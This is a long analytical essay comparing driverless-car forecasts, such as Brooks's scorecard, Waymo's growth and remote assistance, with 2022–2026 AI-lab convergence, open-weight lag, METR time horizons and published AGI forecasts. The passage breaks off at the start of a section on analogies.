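Driverless cars have got further than fusion. In late 2026, anyone in Dallas or San Francisco can pay for a taxi with nobody at the wheel. But a decade earlier, dozens of companies were testing cars on public roads, and their executives promised far more than this, mostly by 2021.

### One family of teams

The technology is older than the companies. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks remembers a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. He thinks the public began to see such cars as practical only in 2007, after DARPA, the American military's research agency, organized a race.

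In DARPA's first race, held in 2004, the best vehicle covered about seven miles of a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford won. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, six finished a course in moving traffic on the streets of a disused air base, and Carnegie Mellon won. Observers had good reason to expect rapid progress after these three races.

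Google started a project in January 2009 with leaders from both winning teams, including Sebastian Thrun of Stanford and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Urmson left and co-founded Aurora. Bryan Salesky, who had worked on Carnegie Mellon's 2007 car and then at Google, co-founded Argo AI. Jesse Levinson of Stanford's 2007 team co-founded Zoox, and Kyle Vogt, who as a student had worked on an entry for the first race, co-founded Cruise. Uber hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre in 2015.

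The teams also used similar equipment. Five of the six finishers in 2007 used the same make of lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light, and most of the later companies combined lidar with detailed maps. Tesla, which relied on cameras, was the main exception. More than 60 companies held California test permits in 2019, but their optimism amounted to far fewer than 60 independent judgements, because so many of their engineers had learned from the same races and the same Google project.

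### What the companies promised

The table lists eight well-known forecasts from seven companies.

| Company and date | Promise | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | Volunteers near Phoenix rode with an employee at the wheel, and tests with an empty driver's seat had just begun |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance that a person had to supervise |
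| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals, in high volume, in a ride service in 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI ran cars with safety drivers |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | People drove nearly all of them |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla had not made the trip |
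| GM (Cruise), November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | GM had postponed the launch |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production starting in 2020, enough for a million rides a day | Waymo had hundreds of cars in 2022 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | There were none |

All eight failed. Google came closest. In October 2020, three years late, Waymo began offering the public rides near Phoenix with no one at the wheel.

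A larger collection gives the same result. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a list of 20 forecasts that Brooks has tracked since 2017, most by senior executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he finds that none has come true, on time or late. He uses the list to show how strong the hype was, and companies that gave no date can't appear on it, so it probably exaggerates how wrong the whole industry was. Even so, if the errors had been independent, some forecasts would have been too late, but all 18 were too early. The executives had similar information and the same need to impress investors, much like the fusion companies now promising power in the 2030s.

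Many companies left before driverless taxis spread. Uber handed its programme to Aurora in December 2020, and Lyft sold its own to Toyota in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022, and Apple ended its car project in 2024. According to Brooks, Cruise had been the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major American city. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about it. GM suspended the service that autumn and disbanded it in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

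The number of teams therefore fell while the technology was starting to work. A forecaster who took a shrinking field as a sign of failure would have become more pessimistic in 2022 and 2023, just before Waymo's fastest growth.

### Why demonstrations misled

A demonstration shows that a car can complete a drive. A taxi service depends on how often the car fails. If it fails on any given mile with probability *q*, and failures are independent, the chance of driving *d* miles without one is

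(1 − *q*)^*d*

A car that succeeds on 99 percent of miles will finish a ten-mile demonstration about 90 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent, it will finish 99.9 percent of the time. A passenger on one trip could hardly tell the two cars apart, but the second fails a hundred times less often. Over four million miles, which is roughly what Waymo's fleet drove each week in early 2026, the first car would fail 40,000 times and the second 400. (The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that have to complete many steps in a row.)

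Retries make a demonstration even less informative. Google's team set itself ten 100-mile routes and had driven them all by late 2010. A car that fails on average once every 100 miles has a 37 percent chance of completing such a route, so a team that can try again will soon succeed.

The remaining failures are also harder to remove, because each kind is rare. Suppose engineers rank the kinds of difficulty from most to least common, and the *k*th kind occurs at a rate proportional to 1/*k*². After they have solved the first *K* kinds, the remaining failures are roughly proportional to 1/*K*. To cut those failures a hundredfold, they must solve about a hundred times as many kinds, and the last of these occur about a ten-thousandth as often as the *K*th kind. Nobody has established that difficulties follow this pattern, and one general improvement can remove many kinds at once. But the model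 shows how a team could make impressive progress in two years and still need another ten.

Waymo's cars were still encountering rare situations after more than 200 million driverless miles. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded road but did not stop, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles to change their software (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). It soon issued another recall because its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*). The cars returned to freeways at the end of July. In November California barred them from freeways over incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual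 traffic control*).

School buses have been an equally persistent problem. Waymo issued a software fix in late 2025 because its cars were passing buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that regulators are now asking whether the fix worked, since most of the violations came after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. Human drivers also pass school buses and drive into floods, so these failures don't make the cars more dangerous than people, but they do show that a rare problem can persist after a company knows about it.

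### Commercial service in late 2026

Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet had passed 4,000 vehicles (RTTNews, 2026, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 357,000 a week and 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to state regulator's data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). But from July to September, the cars carried no rider for 47.9 percent of their miles, which makes each paid mile more expensive.

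Waymo's ridership has grown fast, but more slowly than a simple extrapolation suggested. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected that they might reach a million by early 2026. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported over 400,000 in February. That is about 57,000 a day, compared with the million a day Waymo talked about in 2018.

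Other services are much smaller. Tesla offers driverless rides in at least six cities, and Amazon's Zoox also carries passengers, but the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026) describes both as nowhere near Waymo's scale. Hyundai's Motional began fully driverless rides for Uber customers in Las Vegas in December (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). China's Baidu received its first permits for commercial driverless service in 2022, in Chongqing and Wuhan, and WeRide started in Abu Dhabi in late 2025 (Jacobs, *The global robotaxi rollout is accelerating faster than expected*).

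Several kinds of study find that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do.

| Evidence | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues (2024), using federal crash reports | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with an injury |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Kusano and colleagues (2025), peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries |
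| Teoh and colleagues (2026), of an institute that insurers fund | Not comparable | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police |
| Waymo's own analysis, to June 2026 | Over 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarizes both Kusano studies and the insurers' result. The insurance figures come from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and the last row comes from Waymo. Waymo's staff carried out the Kusano studies, so the most important check is the insurers' institute, which also finds a large reduction.

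The injury figures probably make the cars look somewhat safer than they are. Jang finds that 52 percent of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger, so there was nobody inside to be hurt. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes he compared and in 66 percent of the human-driven ones, but leaving out the empty cars narrows that gap by about 42 percent. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

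Deaths are too rare to show yet whether driverless cars are safer than average. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 250 million miles (three divided by that rate) to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer than average, and any death would increase the miles needed.

### How much people still help

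Driverless cars can request advice from remote staff. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. Its cars can reject their advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies the office asked refused to say how often such staff step in. It also cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

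In California's data for July to September, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a car, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one every 200 miles, whereas Brooks had written that people believed the companies' cars needed help every few miles. The count may leave out questions that staff answer while the car keeps moving, but Waymo's staffing also makes the higher rate hard to believe. At the California rate, four million miles a week would give each of the 70 staff fewer than two stops an hour. If the cars needed help every four miles, each staff member would get a new request about every 42 seconds, day and night.

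Even if each car rarely needs remote help, the service can be limited when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Some of them sent requests for staff to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of these vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that every robotaxi depends on remote people, and that the useful question is whether the car and its helpers are safe enough together.

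### Five dates of arrival

How long driverless cars took depends on what counts as arrival.

| Standard | Date | Years after Google began |
|---|---|---|
| One passenger rides alone on public roads | 2015, Austin | 6 |
| The public can pay for rides with no one at the wheel in one area | 2020, near Phoenix | 11 |
| The same in the centre of a major city | 2022, San Francisco | 13 |
| One company serves more than ten American cities | 2026 | 17 |
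| A car drives anywhere a person could, in any weather | Not yet | More than 17 |

The field was crowded in 2017, and a forecaster who concluded from this that a paid driverless service in one area was less than ten years away was right, with seven years to spare. Another forecaster could have used the same evidence to predict a privately owned car that could drive itself anywhere within ten years, and will be wrong unless one appears within months. Many of the promises companies made in 2016 and 2017 fell between the two, such as a large fleet in many cities, but were based on prototypes that had met only the first standard.

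The meaning of "self-driving car" has also shifted. Brooks points out that it originally meant a car that a family could own and send anywhere, with no further human input, whereas people now mean a taxi service. Forecasters who don't write down their standard in advance can later claim success or failure as they like.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, when most of the industry was promising driverless fleets within three years or so, and committed to reviewing the list every year until 2050. In most of the predictions, he named a year before which something would not happen.

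| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Brooks denied in 2024 that Cruise had achieved it, because people were intervening |
| Such taxis over wider areas in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Waymo serves 14 cities, with cars it uses only as taxis |
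| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Far off |
| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the rider likes, in part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service comes close |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

He concludes that his predictions have held up well and were, overall, slightly too optimistic. The format of the predictions helps his record, because a prediction that something will not happen before 2032 can fail only if it happens before then. A forecaster who named late dates for everything would have a perfect score for years.

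Brooks's 2032 prediction is the one in doubt. He conceded in 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He put the prediction in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" rather than marking it wrong, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo sometimes drops him away from his house. In a forum thread, calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one reader accused him of "rules lawyering" and cited Waymo's roughly 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. That figure counts handovers during testing and is a poor measure of how often the cars request remote advice, but even one stop every 200 miles would support much the same point. Brooks is right that the companies had promised cars that needed no such help. But for a passenger crossing San Francisco, the service he expected no earlier than 2032 already exists.

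Some of his newer judgements are also out of date. In January 2026 he thought Tesla was not on a path to a real service, but by September it was offering driverless rides on a small scale in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. He expected Waymo to finish the year in about ten cities, but it was in 14 by September.

Brooks underestimated how soon one company could make a driverless taxi work in a difficult city, but his sceptical dates for how widely such taxis would spread have been far more accurate than those of the companies building them. Waymo would have to add at least 36 large cities by the end of 2027 to prove his 2028 prediction wrong, and it added nine in the first nine months of 2026.

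## AI laboratories, 2022 to 2026

Most driverless-car companies gave up before driverless taxis spread. The companies that build large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text) have instead drawn closer together as the technology improved. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and for almost a year nobody else had a model as good as GPT-4. By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were trading the lead, and the best model that anyone could download was about three months behind theirs. Companies that learn from one another would stay close together even if transformative AI were decades away, so the fact that many teams are reaching the same point together is not enough to show that it is near.

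### Reasoning models as a multiple

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and becomes more likely to produce the attempts that succeeded. OpenAI released the first widely available one, a preview of o1, in September 2024. The table gives the dates of the first comparable models from four rivals.

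| Company | Model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| Moonshot | k0-math, for mathematics only | 16 November 2024 | 65 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | R1 and Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |

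The November models were previews, and the claim that they came close to o1-preview rested mostly on the companies' own mathematics tests. Outsiders could download and test Alibaba's model immediately, but they could not download one from DeepSeek until it released the full R1 in January. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares when models first passed the same score, also puts the gap between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months.

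The rivals knew a good deal about what OpenAI had done, so five companies in about four months is less clear a multiple than it looks. OpenAI's announcement explained that it had used reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and included graphs of accuracy rising with the amount of training and with the time the model spent on each answer. OpenAI kept the training recipe secret and hid most of the raw chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons. The rivals therefore knew that a method existed but still had to work it out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first runner proved it possible.

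Much of the groundwork was also public. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models solve more problems when a prompt leads them to write out the steps. In February 2024 DeepSeek had published the training method it later used for R1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer earns a reward *r*. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

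where *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is its standard deviation. An answer that does better than the rest of its group becomes more likely, so developers don't need a separate model to judge how good each step is.

DeepSeek and Moonshot published their papers in the same week of January 2025, and neither could have copied the other's. Both found that rewarding correct final answers was enough, without the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders suspected OpenAI of using. This shared finding is the most independent part of the story, but both teams were trying to match OpenAI's o1, which DeepSeek's paper credits with first showing the benefit of longer chains of thought.

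The 130 days therefore measure how quickly a capable team can reproduce something it knows to be possible, rather than the waiting time, which would start when reasoning models first became possible. Physicists likewise confirmed fission within weeks of hearing about it because they already had the equipment. A forecaster in August 2024 would have seen some published research on reasoning and press reports of a secret OpenAI project, but none of the rival models in the table, which appeared after the breakthrough and so could not have served as a warning.

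### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led in turn. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

These figures are for individual models, so they overstate how often the lead moved between companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, followed by OpenAI's o1 for another 98. OpenAI, which released the first reasoning models, therefore led for 194 days, even though four rivals released reasoning models in that time. In 2025 it led for another 119 consecutive days with o3-pro and GPT-5.

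Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0. The uncertainty range for each score ran from about 158 to about 170, so nobody could tell from the scores which model was better.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores from 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 169 points, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. The top score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so a three-point gap equals about ten weeks of progress at that rate. Google had not been this close to the lead since February.

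The lead has since changed again, at least on the index of Artificial Analysis, another company that compares models. Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on that index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Models with similar overall scores can differ widely on a hard task. Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game that takes hundreds of decisions to win. Mantell and Stewart report that at the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent of its games and GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent, while the other models won almost none. The best human players win about 85 percent. An index that averages many tests can therefore make the leading laboratories look closer than they are on the tasks that only the newest models can do.

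### How far open-weight models lag

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the models on their own computers. Several Chinese companies and a few American ones do this, while the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed. The lag between closed and open-weight models depends on how analysts measure it and what they test.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
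|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, Epoch's general index | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Same | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Best Chinese model, Epoch's general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Best open-weight model, Epoch's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis's index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
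| Amazon's Ergo, same index | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Epoch AI estimated the four-month lag by comparing the best open model on each day with the closed models that had led before it. It counted the open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the average lag rises to six months. The six-month figure fits the other measurements better, since open models were eight points behind on average, and at 16 points a year, eight points takes six months.

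Raschka (2026) calculated the two December figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The measurement date matters because the lag grows by a day for every day without a new release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. A company that reports a model's lag on release day is therefore always reporting it at its smallest.

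All of these figures probably understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests, which developers can practise on, underestimate it by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. The post also mentions a bias that overstates the gap. The first model to pass a given score has often been lucky, and closed models get more attempts because analysts test more of them.

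Release dates are a poor guide to what a laboratory can already do. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, a delay about as long as the average lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones. If the leading laboratory holds back its best model, its rivals will seem to be catching up even when they aren't.

Some news coverage ignored the lag. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* in July 2026, when Moonshot had a model near the frontier that cost 40 percent less than its rivals. But every model that had led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. A model three months behind the best can still take customers from the leaders if it is cheap.

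### What the laboratories share

Most of the companies build on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. They train their models on overlapping collections of web text. Outside China, nearly all except Google rely heavily on Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, including some that American export rules forbid them to buy, according to Axios. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers often move between the other laboratories.

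Ideas also spread without anyone changing jobs. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, though little information was public. Epoch AI offers this as evidence that outsiders can often rebuild a breakthrough from a description of it. But copying takes time, because a team has to find out which parts of the idea matter and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run.

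Companies can also train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is loosely called distillation. DeepSeek showed how well this works by training smaller models on answers from its own model, R1. A model with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6 percent on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent, so there are limits to how much a small model can learn this way. About four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output were enough for this training.

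Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing the same with its Claude models on an industrial scale. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A company can also pick up a rival's outputs unintentionally. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

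Copying probably explains how companies with far less computing power keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold disadvantage, but not a tenfold one. It cautions that the evidence is thin and that models trained this way may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere.

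New teams can join quickly under these conditions. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that some Chinese companies began building their own large models only after DeepSeek's success and reached roughly the level of the best open ones in six months. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the industry who say that DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and the others add the final stages of training. This is hearsay, but if it is even partly true, a forecaster who counts six separate Chinese laboratories is counting DeepSeek's work several times.

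### Two readings of convergence

The gaps may be narrow because laboratories with the same inputs will take the same next step at about the same time, or because transformative AI is near and this is making the laboratories converge.

Epoch AI supports the shared-inputs reading. It thinks the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed roughly constant because the ratio of their computing power has too. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) makes a similar argument about science in general. It cites evidence that nearly simultaneous papers can be predicted from how closely their authors' fields overlap. If so, a near-simultaneous discovery mainly reflects what the discoverers had in common. The argument isn't about AI companies, which publish much less than scientists do, but they make up for that by hiring one another's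 staff and studying one another's products.

A simple model shows why narrow gaps say so little about nearness. Let *C*(*t*) be the leader's capability at time *t*, and suppose that the followers reach each level *L* months later, so that their capability is *C*(*t* − *L*). If transformative AI requires a capability of *C*\*, the leader gets there when

*C*(*t*) = *C*\*

The lag *L* does not appear in this equation. Followers can stay three months behind a leader whether the leader is one year or fifty years from the goal. Companies that copy one another would converge in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and convergence alone should barely change a forecast.

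The argument that similar progress at several laboratories means transformative AI is near becomes stronger if nothing essential is missing between today's models and transformative AI. Several companies have now turned more computing power into better models by similar methods, so their progress is unlikely to depend on one team's luck or secret. If those methods are sufficient all the way, transformative AI depends mostly on money and chips, and having several well-funded companies makes it less likely that one failure will delay it. But this argument depends mostly on the assumption that nothing essential is missing, and a forecaster who accepts that assumption can get an early date from the trend in capability without counting laboratories.

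If the premise is false, convergence could make matters worse. Teams that use the same method miss the same problems, as happened with the pinch machines of 1958 and the later tokamaks. If language models lack some prerequisite, ten companies building them will probably all run into the same obstacle.

### A more direct measure

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tries to measure what models can do on a scale that means something outside the test. Its staff give models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people need for each. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve of the form

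P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* sets how steeply success falls. The model's time horizon is *h*, the length of task it completes half the time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It had doubled roughly every seven months over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond that.

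The table shows how long a model with a 16-hour horizon would take to reach two longer ones at different rates of doubling.

| Doubling time | To a working month (167 hours) | To a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

These dates depend on measurements that could have come out differently, so forecasters can argue about them in a way that a count of laboratories doesn't allow. If the horizon stops growing, the forecast dates move later, even if every laboratory stays within weeks of the others.

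METR cautions that the horizon is not the length of time a model can work unsupervised, and that the test tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A 50 percent success rate is also too low for many jobs. If *β* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to four hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to ten minutes. The demonstrations of driverless cars likewise did not show how much less the cars could do reliably.

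Nobody knows what time horizon on METR's measure would make AI transformative, whereas fusion researchers could compare their triple product with a threshold they had calculated from physics. Two forecasters who agree on the trend in time horizons can therefore still disagree by years about when AI will become transformative.

The models look less capable in a trial of ordinary office work than the horizons suggest. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, including writing short research articles, building data tools and designing experiments. Each model had one attempt and no help. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met the standard for publication, though the closed models did well on coding and data analysis. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are only three or four months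 behind. Eleven tasks at one organization are too few to be conclusive, but they are closer to the work an employer would pay for.

### Whether a crowded field makes progress gradual

An extrapolation like METR's assumes that progress will stay fairly smooth. Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether it would in conversations in 2021, when language models were much weaker. In the follow-up discussion by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, the dispute depends largely on how many people are already looking for the next advance.

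Christiano claims that valuable technology generally takes a great deal of work, and that larger rewards generally attract more people to do it. He argues that the more people have searched an area, the less likely a small idea is to produce a big jump, because somebody would probably have found it already. He expects this to hold especially well in large industries such as semiconductors and machine learning. The Wright brothers' lead over everyone else is consistent with his view, since their first airplane had little commercial value and few people were competing to build one. By the time airplanes mattered to the economy, many companies were improving them step by step.

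Yudkowsky agrees that inventions often take a lot of work but doesn't think it follows, as Christiano concludes, that progress will be gradual. Some advances need 20 people, or even 200, and he doubts that a core research group gains much from growing past about 50. Christiano also has to assume that the decisive system will cost something like $100 billion, that several companies will first spend $10 billion each, and that the smaller sum will buy a large share of the benefit. If any of these assumptions is wrong, one group could find something important that a crowded field had missed.

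Rob Bensinger, who sides with Yudkowsky, adds that markets can't anticipate undiscovered facts of nature. How hard it was to build a nuclear bomb depended on physics, and nobody in 1800 could have worked it out from the history of other inventions. Bensinger thinks the impact of the first AI that can reason like a human scientist will likewise depend on what such reasoning can do, not on precedents such as the modest first steam engine.

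Rohin Shah replies that a pattern across many fields is still evidence, even when nobody can explain it. If one technology in 20 has had a sudden large impact, he would start with about a 5 percent chance that AI will have one, then look for a reason to change that estimate. For the bomb, a new kind of physics would have been such a reason. He sees no equivalent in AI unless human-like intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do, and he suspects the real disagreement is about whether it does.

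The starting figure of 5 percent is uncertain. A forum reader reviewed the histories of 50 technologies and judged that 12 (24 percent) had plausibly seen a big jump at some point. Shah replied that this was a reasonable figure for a big jump at any point in a technology's history, but that his figure for the specific question about AI was much lower. Some of the 12 also look doubtful. One is the type of transistor now used in computer chips, but the cost of computing fell at about the same rate before and after its invention.

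The record since 2021 supports Christiano on competition. Once several companies were spending heavily, none of them kept a long lead, and rivals reproduced even a new method like o1's within months. The record also gives Yudkowsky's view some support. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which did not use long chains of thought, scored 129 on Epoch's index. The small reasoning model o3-mini, which OpenAI released ten weeks later, scored 141. At the recent pace, a 12-point gain takes about nine months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also notes that faster overall progress roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Companies in a crowded field had therefore left a valuable idea unused, although the resulting jump was far smaller than the one Yudkowsky fears.

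Neither result settles the dispute about transformative AI, because Yudkowsky's claim concerns a system that no one had built. Christiano's view is more useful to a forecaster. If crowded fields progress gradually, parallel effort makes a trend more trustworthy, though the date still has to come from the trend. If Yudkowsky is right, a smooth trend could break without warning, even with many competitors.

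### Forecasts in 2026

All forecasters in 2026 could see the narrow gaps between laboratories, but their dates for advanced AI still ranged over more than twenty years.

| Source | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, scenario of April 2025 | AI does any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading laboratory, faster and more cheaply | 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system passes a conversation test, a language puzzle test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
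| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour adversarial conversation test, assembles a model car, and passes expert-level question and coding tests | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Same | 2050 |

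The first row comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he leads. It describes one plausible course of events, not a median forecast. The group relies heavily on METR's horizon, and its April 2026 update uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. The group's early dates therefore depend on how fast models' measured abilities are growing, and hardly at all on how many companies have reached the same level.

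Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from the public, and more than 1,800 people contributed to each of the two questions. The two predicted dates are four years apart, although both groups had largely the same evidence. The question with the later date requires a robot to assemble a physical model, and a system could do every other task in the table years before it could do that.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records). Its definition is the most demanding in the table, because a single occupation in which AI falls short would delay the date. The medians assume that such AI arrives before 2100, so they leave out the panel's doubt about whether it will. The median panelist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that it had arrived.

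Different definitions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but probably not all of it. Writing software is only one of the occupations in the institute's definition, and a forecaster who expects AI to do all of it by 2027 would need a reason to think the other occupations will take another 23 years. The institute has also reported that its median expert seems to have substantially underestimated recent progress on tests.

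## When a comparison between eras holds

Forecasters who disagree by decades about AI often disagree about which earlier technology it resembles. Kokotajlo compares AI with the airplane. Brooks thinks reaching human-level intelligence is more like reaching the Moon, which no airplane can do. AI has something in common with both, so a forecaster needs a way to tell which similarities matter.

### What makes an analogy sound

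In an argument by analogy, someone observes that a familiar case (the source) resembles a less familiar one (the target) in some ways, and concludes that the target also shares a further feature of the source. People often judge such arguments by counting similarities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses an example to explain why this fails. "Has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour tend to gather in groups is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

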